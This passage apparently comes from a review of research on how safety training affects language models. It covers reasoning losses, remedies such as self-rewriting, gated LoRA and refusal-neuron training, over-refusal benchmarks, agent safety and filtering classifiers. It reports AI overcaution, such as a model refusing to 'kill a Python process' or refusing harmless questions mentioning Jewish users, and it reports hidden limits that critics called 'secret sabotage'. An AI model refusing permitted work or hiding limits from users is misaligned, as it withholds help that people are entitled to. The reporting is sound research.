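For the other two models, Huang and colleagues measured reasoning only with GPQA. Each cell below shows GPQA accuracy, then the attack success rate.

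| Model | Before safety training | After short refusals | After long refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 / 60.4 | 35.35 / 0.8 | 51.52 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek | 55.56 / 50.7 | 40.40 / 6.3 | 54.55 / 42.1 |
| LIMO | 49.49 / 29.5 | 34.85 / 1.2 | 41.41 / 30.5 |

After training on the long refusals, LIMO lost eight points of accuracy and became no safer. The DeepSeek model lost only about one point, or two questions out of 198, but it still answered 42.1% of the harmful questions.

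### Why SafeChain looked free to its makers

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had reported the opposite result for the same collection. They trained two small reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 series on it and found that the models became safer while keeping their performance on six mathematics and programming tests.

Several differences could explain the disagreement. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same R1 series wrote the SafeChain reasoning, so the text probably resembled what the two small models would have written anyway. Huang and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it fits their finding that their DeepSeek model lost almost nothing. The amount and mix of data also differed. The full SafeChain collection has about 40,000 examples, while Huang and colleagues used 1,000 plainly harmful requests, repeated five times, so nearly all of their training was in refusing.

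SafeChain may also do little harm to reasoning because it barely changes how a model responds to dangerous requests. When Sun and colleagues compared safety methods on a seven-billion-parameter R1 model, 51.7% of its answers were safe without further training, 59.3% after training on SafeChain, and 94.3% after training on another dataset, STAR-1.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but the two results are compatible. Training on SafeChain can leave the scores of models that resemble the one that wrote it almost unchanged, and still lower those of s1.1-32B and LIMO by seven or eight points. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the SafeChain version of s1.1-32B failed to refuse a request for the "f word" in Spanish and no longer knew the answer. It replied that no direct equivalent begins with f, and listed some other vulgar words.

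### Two explanations for the loss

One explanation is that supervised fine-tuning makes every word of an example more likely, including words that have nothing to do with safety. If another model wrote the examples, the model being trained also learns to phrase things and reason like that other model, but it needs its own way of reasoning to solve mathematics problems. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, co-written by Huang, calls this a gap between two distributions, the text the model would naturally produce and the text it has to imitate.

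The researchers tested the idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. As they added more short refusals to the training data, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like its original answers, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then fixed the number of examples at 600, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as they replaced a growing share with versions that s1.1-7B had reworded itself.

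That is good evidence that the wording matters, but it is less clear that the model loses reasoning ability. The researchers attribute part of the difference between old and new answers to stock safety phrases that the trained models kept repeating. A model that responds to an algebra problem with "I should not answer this question" scores zero, even if it could have solved the problem. Some of the measured drop in performance may therefore be misplaced refusal, which would be easier to repair than lost skill.

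The other explanation is that ordinary training changes parameters that the model uses for every request. *CLEAR* (2026) argues that the changes that teach a model to refuse a bomb recipe still apply when somebody asks it to add up a bill. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) located small groups of neurons that produce refusals and found that the membership of these groups drifts during safety training. They suspect that this drift also changes parameters that the model needs for other work.

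Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Developers can change what the model imitates or limit where and when the training takes effect.

### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* proposes, as a remedy, having the model rewrite its own training data. The researchers show the model the reasoning from a safety example and ask it to restate it in its own words, then do the same with the final answer. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or comments on the task instead of doing it, they keep the original text. Then they fine-tune the model as usual.

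The experiments used three collections of about 1,000 examples each. These include STAR-1, which contains reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT, whose examples follow a fixed sequence in which the model restates the request, judges whether it is harmful and then decides how to respond. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests, averaged over three lists.

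| Training data | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss from DirectRefusal and more than half of the loss from R1-ACT, but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. In every case the model remained at least nine points below its starting accuracy. With DirectRefusal, the average for the larger s1.1-32B fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original text, but only to 60.1% with the rewritten text.

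The safety figures depend heavily on the list of requests. The R1-ACT versions gave safe answers to 98.4% of requests on the three lists in the table, but gave harmful answers to 40% of the questions on a fourth list, BeaverTails, with or without rewriting.

The token limit may also have affected the accuracy figures. The researchers allowed each model 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, and a reasoning model that used them up before answering got no credit. This may be why s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, when an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4%. If safety training changed how long the models reason, some of the measured loss or recovery could be due to that change in length.

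In one variation, the researchers trained only a small add-on to a compressed copy of the model. When trained on rewritten text, this version lost no reasoning ability, averaging 59.2% on reasoning, and gave 98.7% safe answers. The comparison version, trained on the original text, had the same three safety scores as the untrained model, so its training had apparently had no effect. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about rewriting, but the first version's result suggests that a small change to a model can be enough to make it refuse.

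Training on only ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%. The researchers infer that the model could already recognize dangerous requests and needed only a little training to act on that ability. If so, many of the examples in a training set of 1,000 near-identical refusals may be unnecessary.

### Correcting the model's own answers

Unlike rewriting, which still starts from somebody else's text, *self-distillation* starts from the model's own answers. The method uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher, and gives only the teacher an extra instruction about refusing harmful requests. The student writes an answer, and at each token, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. No outside model supplies the wording, so training has to change less of what the student has already learned.

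*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found two weaknesses in this method. Once the student is well into a harmful answer, the teacher often cannot steer the text back to safety, and its corrections become unreliable. Most of the corrections are also unrelated to safety. The extra instruction changes the teacher's style, so the student learns to copy small differences in punctuation and phrasing.

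EOPSA deals with the first problem by cutting the student's answers short. At intervals during training, the researchers let the teacher take over after 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens and count how often it reaches a safe ending. They use the longest of these lengths at which the teacher still succeeds at least 75% of the time. For the second problem, they compare the most likely next token of each copy and train only where the difference concerns safety. Examples are a switch from "The" to "But", which can open a refusal, or from "make" to "check". Another language model draws up the list of such words in advance. In simplified notation, training minimizes

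$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\le L,\ t\in\mathcal{K}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,P_S(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $L$ is the length limit and $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of $N$ safety-related positions. $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token given the text so far, $y_{<t}$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are.

In the table, the first number is the average share of safe answers on four lists of harmful requests, and the second is average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and programming.

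| Version | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek R1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 54.41 / 62.79 | 71.37 / 74.65 | 45.17 / 66.66 |
| Fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 88.31 / 57.28 | 92.75 / 72.61 | 92.02 / 66.26 |
| Self-distillation on every token | 83.48 / 60.49 | 94.18 / 73.92 | 75.63 / 66.07 |
| EOPSA | 91.15 / 61.73 | 98.08 / 74.29 | 96.14 / 66.71 |

EOPSA lowered the smallest model's score by about one point and barely changed the others, and it made all three models safer than ordinary fine-tuning did. Liu and colleagues ran each reasoning test three times, and scores on a single test often varied by one to three points between runs. The R1 model's gain of 0.05 is too small to count as an improvement, but Qwen3-1.7B's 5.5-point loss with STAR-1 looks real.

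This took surprisingly little training. EOPSA trained Qwen3-1.7B on about seven tokens per answer, compared with 654 for self-distillation on every token. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used only the tokens at which the teacher begins to consider risk. These averaged less than one per answer, yet the share of safe answers rose from 54% to 89%. That agrees with the experiment on ten examples and supports the view that much of the safety tax comes from changes that safety does not need.

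### Applying the training only to dangerous requests

*CLEAR* starts from the other explanation and tries to keep the safety training away from harmless requests. It builds on *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a common way to train a model cheaply. LoRA freezes the model's original weights, $W$, and learns a small correction, $\Delta W$, which normally applies to every request. CLEAR adds a gate that decides how much of the correction to use:

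$$h' = \big(W + g(x)\,\Delta W\big)h.$$

A layer takes input $h$ and produces output $h'$, and $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the request $x$. When $g(x)=0$, the model behaves exactly as it did before safety training, and when $g(x)=1$, the full correction applies.

The gate is a small network that takes as input the model's internal activity as it processes the request. It learns from requests labeled "safe" or "unsafe", with extra weight on confusing ones, such as harmless questions that sound dangerous. The correction learns only from unsafe requests with safe answers. In use, the model first processes the request with the correction switched off, and the gate sets $g(x)$, which stays fixed for the whole answer.

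On Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CLEAR cut the attack success rate on HarmBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, from 32.3% to 0.5%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.1% to 73.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA made the model about equally safe but lowered its GSM8K accuracy to 66.3% and 66.7%, respectively. In a further test on four sizes of Qwen model, the largest, with seven billion parameters, had the same GSM8K score as before, while its attack success rate fell from 29% to 2%.

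CLEAR preserved general knowledge less well. Its score on MMLU fell from 66.8% to 63.6%, slightly below the scores after ordinary fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA. The gate must have let some of the correction through on these questions, because the score could not have changed if the gate had stayed at 0. MMLU includes questions on medicine, law and computer security, which the gate may rate as riskier than school arithmetic. On Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, GSM8K accuracy fell by nearly five points with CLEAR and by more than eight with ordinary fine-tuning.

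The gate can also score an unsafe request as harmless, and the model then processes it with little or no safety training in force. The gate is a single point of failure that ordinary training doesn't have, and CLEAR's safety depends on how accurately it scores requests unlike those in its training data.

### Training less than one percent of the neurons

Yu and colleagues limit safety training to the neurons that produce refusals. To find them, they attach an on-off switch to each neuron in certain layers and adjust the switches while leaving the model unchanged. The goals are for the neurons left on to refuse harmful requests by themselves, for the rest of the model to comply with those requests, and for as few neurons as possible to stay on. The search selected less than 1% of the neurons in each of three models. Switching these neurons off in Llama-3-8B, before any safety training, raised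 its attack success rate on HarmBench from 48% to 91%.

They then train with LoRA but let the correction reach only the selected neurons:

$$W' = W + M B A.$$

$BA$ is the learned correction, and $M$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that sets every row belonging to other neurons to zero. As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the same number of neurons chosen at random. The results below are for supervised fine-tuning and list the attack success rate on HarmBench first, then accuracy on GSM8K.

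| Version | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 50.31 / 50.34 | 33.96 / 83.09 | 39.62 / 33.43 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 16.98 / 45.79 | 0.63 / 80.52 | 0.63 / 30.63 |
| Random neurons | 18.87 / 49.05 | 20.75 / 84.08 | 9.43 / 31.01 |
| Refusal neurons | 5.66 / 48.90 | 6.92 / 83.17 | 2.52 / 32.68 |

Training the refusal neurons never lowered scores by more than 1.44 points across all three models, two training methods and three tests of general ability. Training random neurons never lowered them by more than 2.42 points, so general ability is preserved mostly because few parameters change, whichever ones they are. The choice of neurons matters more for safety. Over four repetitions, training the refusal neurons gave Llama-3-8B an average attack success rate of 5.5%, compared with 20.3% for random neurons. The other two models showed smaller differences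 in the same direction.

The safety gains did not always carry over to other requests. The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B's attack success rate on the unsafe questions in another test, XSTest, fell only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while ordinary LoRA lowered it to 50.5%. A low safety tax is less impressive if the model has learned to refuse only some kinds of dangerous request.

With DPO, ordinary LoRA never lowered a test score by more than 0.83 points, and Qwen's GSM8K score rose by 3.7 points. This left hardly any safety tax for a special technique to remove. Ordinary DPO left attack success rates of about 16% in Llama and Mistral, but zero in Qwen. Estimates of the safety tax based only on supervised fine-tuning may therefore reflect a weakness of that method rather than a general effect of safety training.

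### Removing the conflict with reasoning

Sun and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train on harmful requests and reasoning problems together. After a warm-up on 100 examples, they pick requests and problems of medium difficulty, since a model learns little from what it already does well. They score answers to harmful requests with the four safety rewards and check mathematics and programming answers directly, for example by running the code.

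At each step, the training computes one direction of change for safety, $g_s$, and another for reasoning, $g_r$. If the two point partly in opposite directions, their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative and a step towards safety damages reasoning. The method then removes the part of the safety step that causes the conflict:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min\big(0,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle\big)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

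Suppose a model had only two parameters, with a reasoning direction $g_r = (1, 0)$ and a safety direction $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Their inner product is negative (−0.6), so they conflict. The corrected safety step is $(0, 0.8)$, which keeps only the part of $g_s$ that does not affect reasoning. When the two directions do not conflict, the formula leaves the safety step unchanged.

Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining errors are small and depend on the square of the step size. The proof covers the reasoning problems used to calculate $g_r$, which the method chooses partly by how little they conflict with safety. This selection preserves more of the safety training, but it is most likely to leave out the problems most at risk of damage.

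For the seven-billion-parameter R1 model, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average reasoning score fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by six points, but small gains on other tests offset this in the average. The average reasoning scores of the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models rose slightly. Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, on 1,024 processors. Its score on MMLU, the only test of general ability they report for it in their main results, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. They describe the safety tax as effectively eliminated, but these figures show only that it became small.

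The correction accounts for only part of this. Without it, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Without the reasoning problems, it scored 2.5 and 3.6 points lower, respectively. Users have no reason to mind the added reasoning problems, but including them makes any loss from safety training harder to isolate, because a steady before-and-after score could reflect a real loss that the extra practice made up for.

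### Different answers for the same model and data

Some of these papers measured the same thing independently, and their results do not always agree. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports training the same model on the same data, with the same number of passes and the same learning rate. The losses on GPQA were almost the same, at 23 and 25 points, but the loss on MATH500 was 43 points in the first paper and 18 in the second.

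Two papers with several authors in common report different losses from training the seven-billion-parameter R1 model on the STAR-1 collection. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, fell by 1.8 points, while Sun and colleagues found that it fell by 6.1. The average loss, over partly different tests, was 0.4 points in one paper and 4.0 in the other. Training s1.1-7B on STAR-1 led to a loss of 17 points.

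These differences are larger than the reported advantages of most remedies over one another. Training settings, limits on answer length and how a program extracts the final answer could all contribute. The large losses from short, identical refusals appeared in two studies and in models of two sizes, so they are probably real. It is still unclear whether a careful method lowers scores by zero, one or three points.

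The researchers also tested their own methods and chose what to compare them with. None of the five papers compares its method with the other four in its main results. A fair comparison would require training copies of the same model, each with a different method, until all were equally safe on requests that none had seen, then measuring how much reasoning and general ability each had lost.

### Small models and an unusual order of training

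Apart from R1, the models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have eight billion or fewer. Askell and colleagues found that their preamble reduced performance less in larger models, and the same might hold for safety training. The newer studies leave this unclear, because R1 still lost a point on MMLU and the smaller models that Sun and colleagues trained show no steady trend with size.

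The order of training may matter more. Huang and colleagues took models that had finished their reasoning training and trained them only on refusals. This makes the tax easy to measure, because the models can be tested before and after, but nothing in the refusal training rewards them for keeping their reasoning intact. Large developers may work differently. According to DeepSeek's technical report on R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, the model's last stage of reinforcement learning aimed to make it more helpful and harmless while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

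DeepSeek's approach did not make R1 especially safe. Jiang and colleagues found that R1 gave safe answers to 84.7% of plainly worded harmful requests and 62.8% of disguised ones. R1 therefore shows that a model can keep strong reasoning through a final stage that includes some safety training, but not that training everything together makes a model thoroughly safe without losing ability.

A developer's published scores for a finished model do not show the tax either. When a developer trains safety and reasoning together, there is no earlier version without the safety training for comparison. Measuring the tax would mean training a second copy without the safety examples, which would be expensive for a frontier model.

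## Refused legitimate requests and less useful agents

A model can keep its scores in mathematics and science and still refuse to answer a nurse's question about overdoses. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compared ways to protect a model from disguised harmful requests, including two that add protective text to the input. With either of these two, the model refused on average fewer than 1% of the questions in three standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Without protection, it refused 12.22% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the added text raised that rate by 8.34 percentage points in one case and 16.11 in the other.

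### Lists of harmless requests that sound dangerous

Those questions came from XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues first released in 2023. It has 250 handwritten safe requests designed to resemble unsafe ones, plus unsafe requests for contrast. One safe request is for a way to kill a Python process, that is, stop a running program. Llama 2 declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

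OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains roughly 80,000 harmless requests written by language models. It also includes a smaller set of harmful requests to identify models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything.

The measured refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) searches answers for stock refusal words, which takes little compute but misses a model that politely changes the subject. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses an LLM judge to separate direct answers from direct and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also counts partial refusals that withhold help with the harmless reading of a request.

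### Over-refusal in 21 open models

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models for both over-refusal and harmful answers. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Attack success rate, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 4.22 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 0.67 | 4.36 |
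| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 0.00 | 29.71 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 1.56 | 11.70 |

Across all the models, the paper found almost no correlation between over-refusal and the attack success rate (r = −0.032). It concludes that how readily a model refuses is essentially no help in predicting how easily it gives harmful answers.

That conclusion depends heavily on one model. Airavata, from India, refused two fifths of the harmless OR-Bench requests and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, the published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.38 between over-refusal and harmful answers, so models that refused more harmless requests tended to answer fewer harmful ones. With so few models, even that could be chance. Qwen-2.5-7B is better evidence that a model can avoid both mistakes, because it rarely made either.

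Airavata's over-refusal rate was 40.70% on OR-Bench but 1.56% on XSTest, so a result from a single list is a poor guide to a model's general behaviour. The choice of judge matters less for measuring over-refusal than for measuring harm. Two judges from different companies agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal rates (r = 0.990) but poorly on rates of harmful answers (r = 0.356).

Over-refusal affects some users more than others. On another list, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory.

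None of these models is newer than early 2025, and the audit includes no closed models. Closed models can over-refuse too, as Irpan and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Agents that act before they ask

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a search engine or a hospital's record system. Refusal is often the wrong goal for an agent. For example, if somebody asks it to send firefighters to a burning building, refusing may be the most dangerous thing it can do.

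In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied such cases with ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks. One language model simulates the tools, and another rates the agent's actions from 0 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient but does not say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and wrote it into the patient's record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

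All 19 open models that Plaut tested scored poorly for safety. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Developers had already given safety training to the four models chosen for further training, but learning to refuse dangerous questions in a chat had evidently not taught them to check a dose.

Plaut used DPO to train those four models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from attempts at the tasks by 27 language models, and the preferred attempt had to score at least two points higher. Some versions learned from pairs chosen for safety, some from pairs chosen for helpfulness, some from one and then the other, and some from pairs chosen on the average of both scores. Plaut trained on half the tasks and tested on the rest, using a different model as the judge.

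To see how much safety survived later training in helpfulness, Plaut calculated

$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}.$$

Here $S$ is the version trained only for safety, $H$ the version trained only for helpfulness, and $S,H$ the version trained for safety and then helpfulness. If their safety scores were 2.5, 1.0 and 2.26, persistence would be (2.26 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0), or 84%. The actual average was also 84%, though results for individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. When models were trained for helpfulness first and then safety, they kept an average of only 11% of the helpfulness gain in one setting and 4% in another.

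These results contrast with earlier findings that further training easily erodes refusals in chat. But Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was simply too weak to change much.

### What a correlation across training runs can prove

Across all training runs, the versions that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. A straight line accounts for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Even the versions trained on the average of both scores followed this trend instead of improving on both.

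Because Plaut chose what to train each version for, the runs are good evidence about the effects of this training on these models. They don't show that making an agent safer must make it less helpful. In many of the runs, Plaut trained for only one of the two scores, which makes a downward slope likely. The runs also share four starting models, one benchmark and one training method, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments.

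Other figures in the paper count against a general trade-off between safety and helpfulness. In the attempts that Plaut used for training, the two were almost unrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$). Before this training, the more helpful open models tended to be slightly safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, compared with 2.25 and 1.39 for Llama 3.1 8B, so an agent can do well at both.

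The training data included examples of using the tools to find out what is safe and then acting, but DPO did not teach the small models to do this. Plaut leaves open whether the method, the amount of data or something deeper caused the failure. The combined training had far fewer usable pairs than the other training setups, so its failure is particularly hard to interpret.

### Rewarding a search agent for safety and usefulness

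Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning in *SafeSearch* (2026). Their agents answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. Searching makes a model more useful but also more dangerous, because the model may look something up for an innocent reason, find harmful details and repeat them.

The researchers mixed about 79,000 quiz questions with 12,000 harmful requests. A correct quiz answer earned a reward of 1. For harmful requests, an unsafe answer received a penalty, and a safe answer earned a larger reward the more helpful it was, on a scale from 1 to 4. For example, a safe answer to a question about writing phishing emails might explain how to recognize them. The agent also received a small reward for each safe search query and a small penalty for each unsafe one.

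The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B in percent. StrongREJECT and WildTeaming are lists of harmful requests, and the requests in WildTeaming are disguised. TriviaQA and HotpotQA are quizzes.

| Version | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildTeaming | Correct, TriviaQA | Correct, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 14.3 | 81.7 | 39.2 | 19.7 |
| Search, no further training | 27.3 | 83.9 | 45.5 | 28.1 |
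| Trained only for correct answers | 36.3 | 87.3 | 54.9 | 38.3 |
| SafeSearch | 3.3 | 15.6 | 54.9 | 39.8 |

Training only for correct answers made the agent more useful and less safe. SafeSearch kept the whole gain in quiz scores and removed most of the harm. A three-billion-parameter model's quiz scores also stayed within about a point, but it still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the WildTeaming requests.

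When Zhan and colleagues rewarded only safe final answers, without also rewarding helpfulness, the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT was slightly lower, at 2.7%. But the average helpfulness of the safe answers fell from 2.62 to 1.83, because the model had learned to refuse and say little else.

The results of SafeSearch and Plaut's ToolEmu experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Plaut measured safety and helpfulness on the same task, where an agent that checks a dose instead of changing it can be safer but less helpful. SafeSearch measured quiz scores on harmless questions and safety on harmful ones, so a model that can tell the two kinds of question apart faces little conflict between the goals.

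The SafeSearch evaluation did not include harmless questions that sound dangerous, where a conflict between safety and usefulness would appear. On StrongREJECT, the SafeSearch agent ran a search for only 4.9% of requests, compared with 68.6% for the agent trained only for correct answers. If it searches as rarely for a journalist investigating kidnappings, the quiz scores would not show it. The same judge supplied the training reward and scored the final answers, which may inflate the method's results.

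### Answering the safe part of a request

A model can often help with part of a request without providing the dangerous part, which OpenAI calls a *safe completion*. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model to either comply or refuse makes its answers depend too much on how a request sounds. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered in full when they phrased the question as an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

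Their method scores the answer instead of the request. In reinforcement learning, the reward for answer $i$ is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i,$$

where $h_i$ is helpfulness and $s_i$ is safety, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a full but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2, while general advice that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the safety rules allow. It can answer a question about how car thieves work, for example, with a broad overview of well-known methods.

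Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to give safe completions. Safe-completion training made answers safer than refusal training did when a request could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe when the request was openly malicious. It also made unsafe answers less severe and safe answers more helpful.

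The matching pair makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of two products. But the researchers averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, so the two averages cover somewhat different sets of answers. Safe completion can also withhold more than the older training did. GPT-5 declined to give the ignition details that o3 provided and suggested safety standards and the manufacturer's data instead, so a professional planning a fireworks display would have found o3 more useful.

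Academic researchers have tried similar ideas on open models. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity so that it still refuses but also explains why and offers safe alternatives. In *SHARD* (2026), Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues have a model write its own training examples. The model restates a sensitive request as a legitimate need that might lie behind it, then rewrites its original answer to meet that need. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the rewrites that an LLM judge rates as more helpful.

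After this training, the judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B's new answers in 89.7% of comparisons and its old ones in 9.1%. The gains were significant for all the models except the two from Mistral. For nearly all the models, the judge rated the new answers just as safe as the old ones, and a separate safety classifier passed between 91.5% and 100% of the new answers.

A high win rate shows that answers improved often, but not by how much. The judge agreed with most human raters on 75.5% of helpfulness comparisons in a sample of 50, although two other judges supported the overall result. The gains came mainly from explicitly harmful requests. Before any fine-tuning, rewritten answers won 63.4% of comparisons and lost 21.4% on those requests, but won 31.9% and lost 32.0% on plainly harmless ones. SHARD therefore does more to make refusals informative than to get models to answer harmless questions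 they would otherwise refuse.

### Classifiers around the model

Developers can also add a filter to a model instead of training the model to be more cautious. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and stop the main model from answering. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its output. When a classifier fired, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

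Anthropic reported that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That rate includes requests the classifiers caught correctly, so it is not an error rate. Anthropic acknowledged that they also caught some harmless requests but gave no figure for these.

Even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are malicious, and that a classifier flags 99 of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Of its 2,097 flagged requests, 1,998 would be harmless, or about 95%. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it also knowingly blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

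An average over all sessions does not show how much some users lost. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on the science questions in GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures. Counting them this way overstates the loss for anyone who received an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. In cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was in effect doing the tasks.

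The clearest measurement comes from comparing two later products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Only vetted users can get Mythos. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable. Fable's stricter safeguards therefore seem to have lowered its score by about five points, even though another Claude model took over the tasks they blocked.

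A classifier leaves the main model's parameters unchanged, so it avoids the safety tax that training causes. A novelist or an accountant may never notice the classifier. But people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as virologists or programmers looking for security flaws, get a weaker model's answer or none at all. Vetted access can give some of them the full model, but only after they apply and are accepted.

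Filters are also easier to tighten or loosen than a trained model. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. In August, Anthropic reduced biology-related rerouting to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and educational questions, but still rerouted virology, toxicology and molecular design. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its programming tool. These are large improvements, but without the original error rates, readers cannot tell how many legitimate requests the classifiers still catch.

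Fable 5 also launched with hidden limits on requests about developing frontier language models. Because the limits were hidden, a researcher affected by mistake would have had no reason to try another model. Anthropic dropped the secrecy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the company called hiding the limits "the wrong tradeoff". It explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch very few harmless requests.

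## Why a harmful-query test can miss manipulation

Refusals, safe completions and classifiers all respond to dangerous content in a user's request, but a model can manipulate a user who asks for nothing dangerous. Measuring manipulation would require different conversations and a different score, so a good result on a harmful-query test does not by itself show that a model rarely manipulates users.

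### Two averages over different conversations

Let $x$ stand for a conversation up to the model's next reply, including who the user is, and let $y$ be the reply that the model $\pi$ writes. Let $C(x,y)$ equal 1 if the reply helps with a harmful request, and let $M(x,y)$ equal 1 if it manipulates the user. Otherwise each equals 0. A harmful-query test estimates

$$R_{\text{query}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}},\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big],$$

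while the rate of manipulation in ordinary use is

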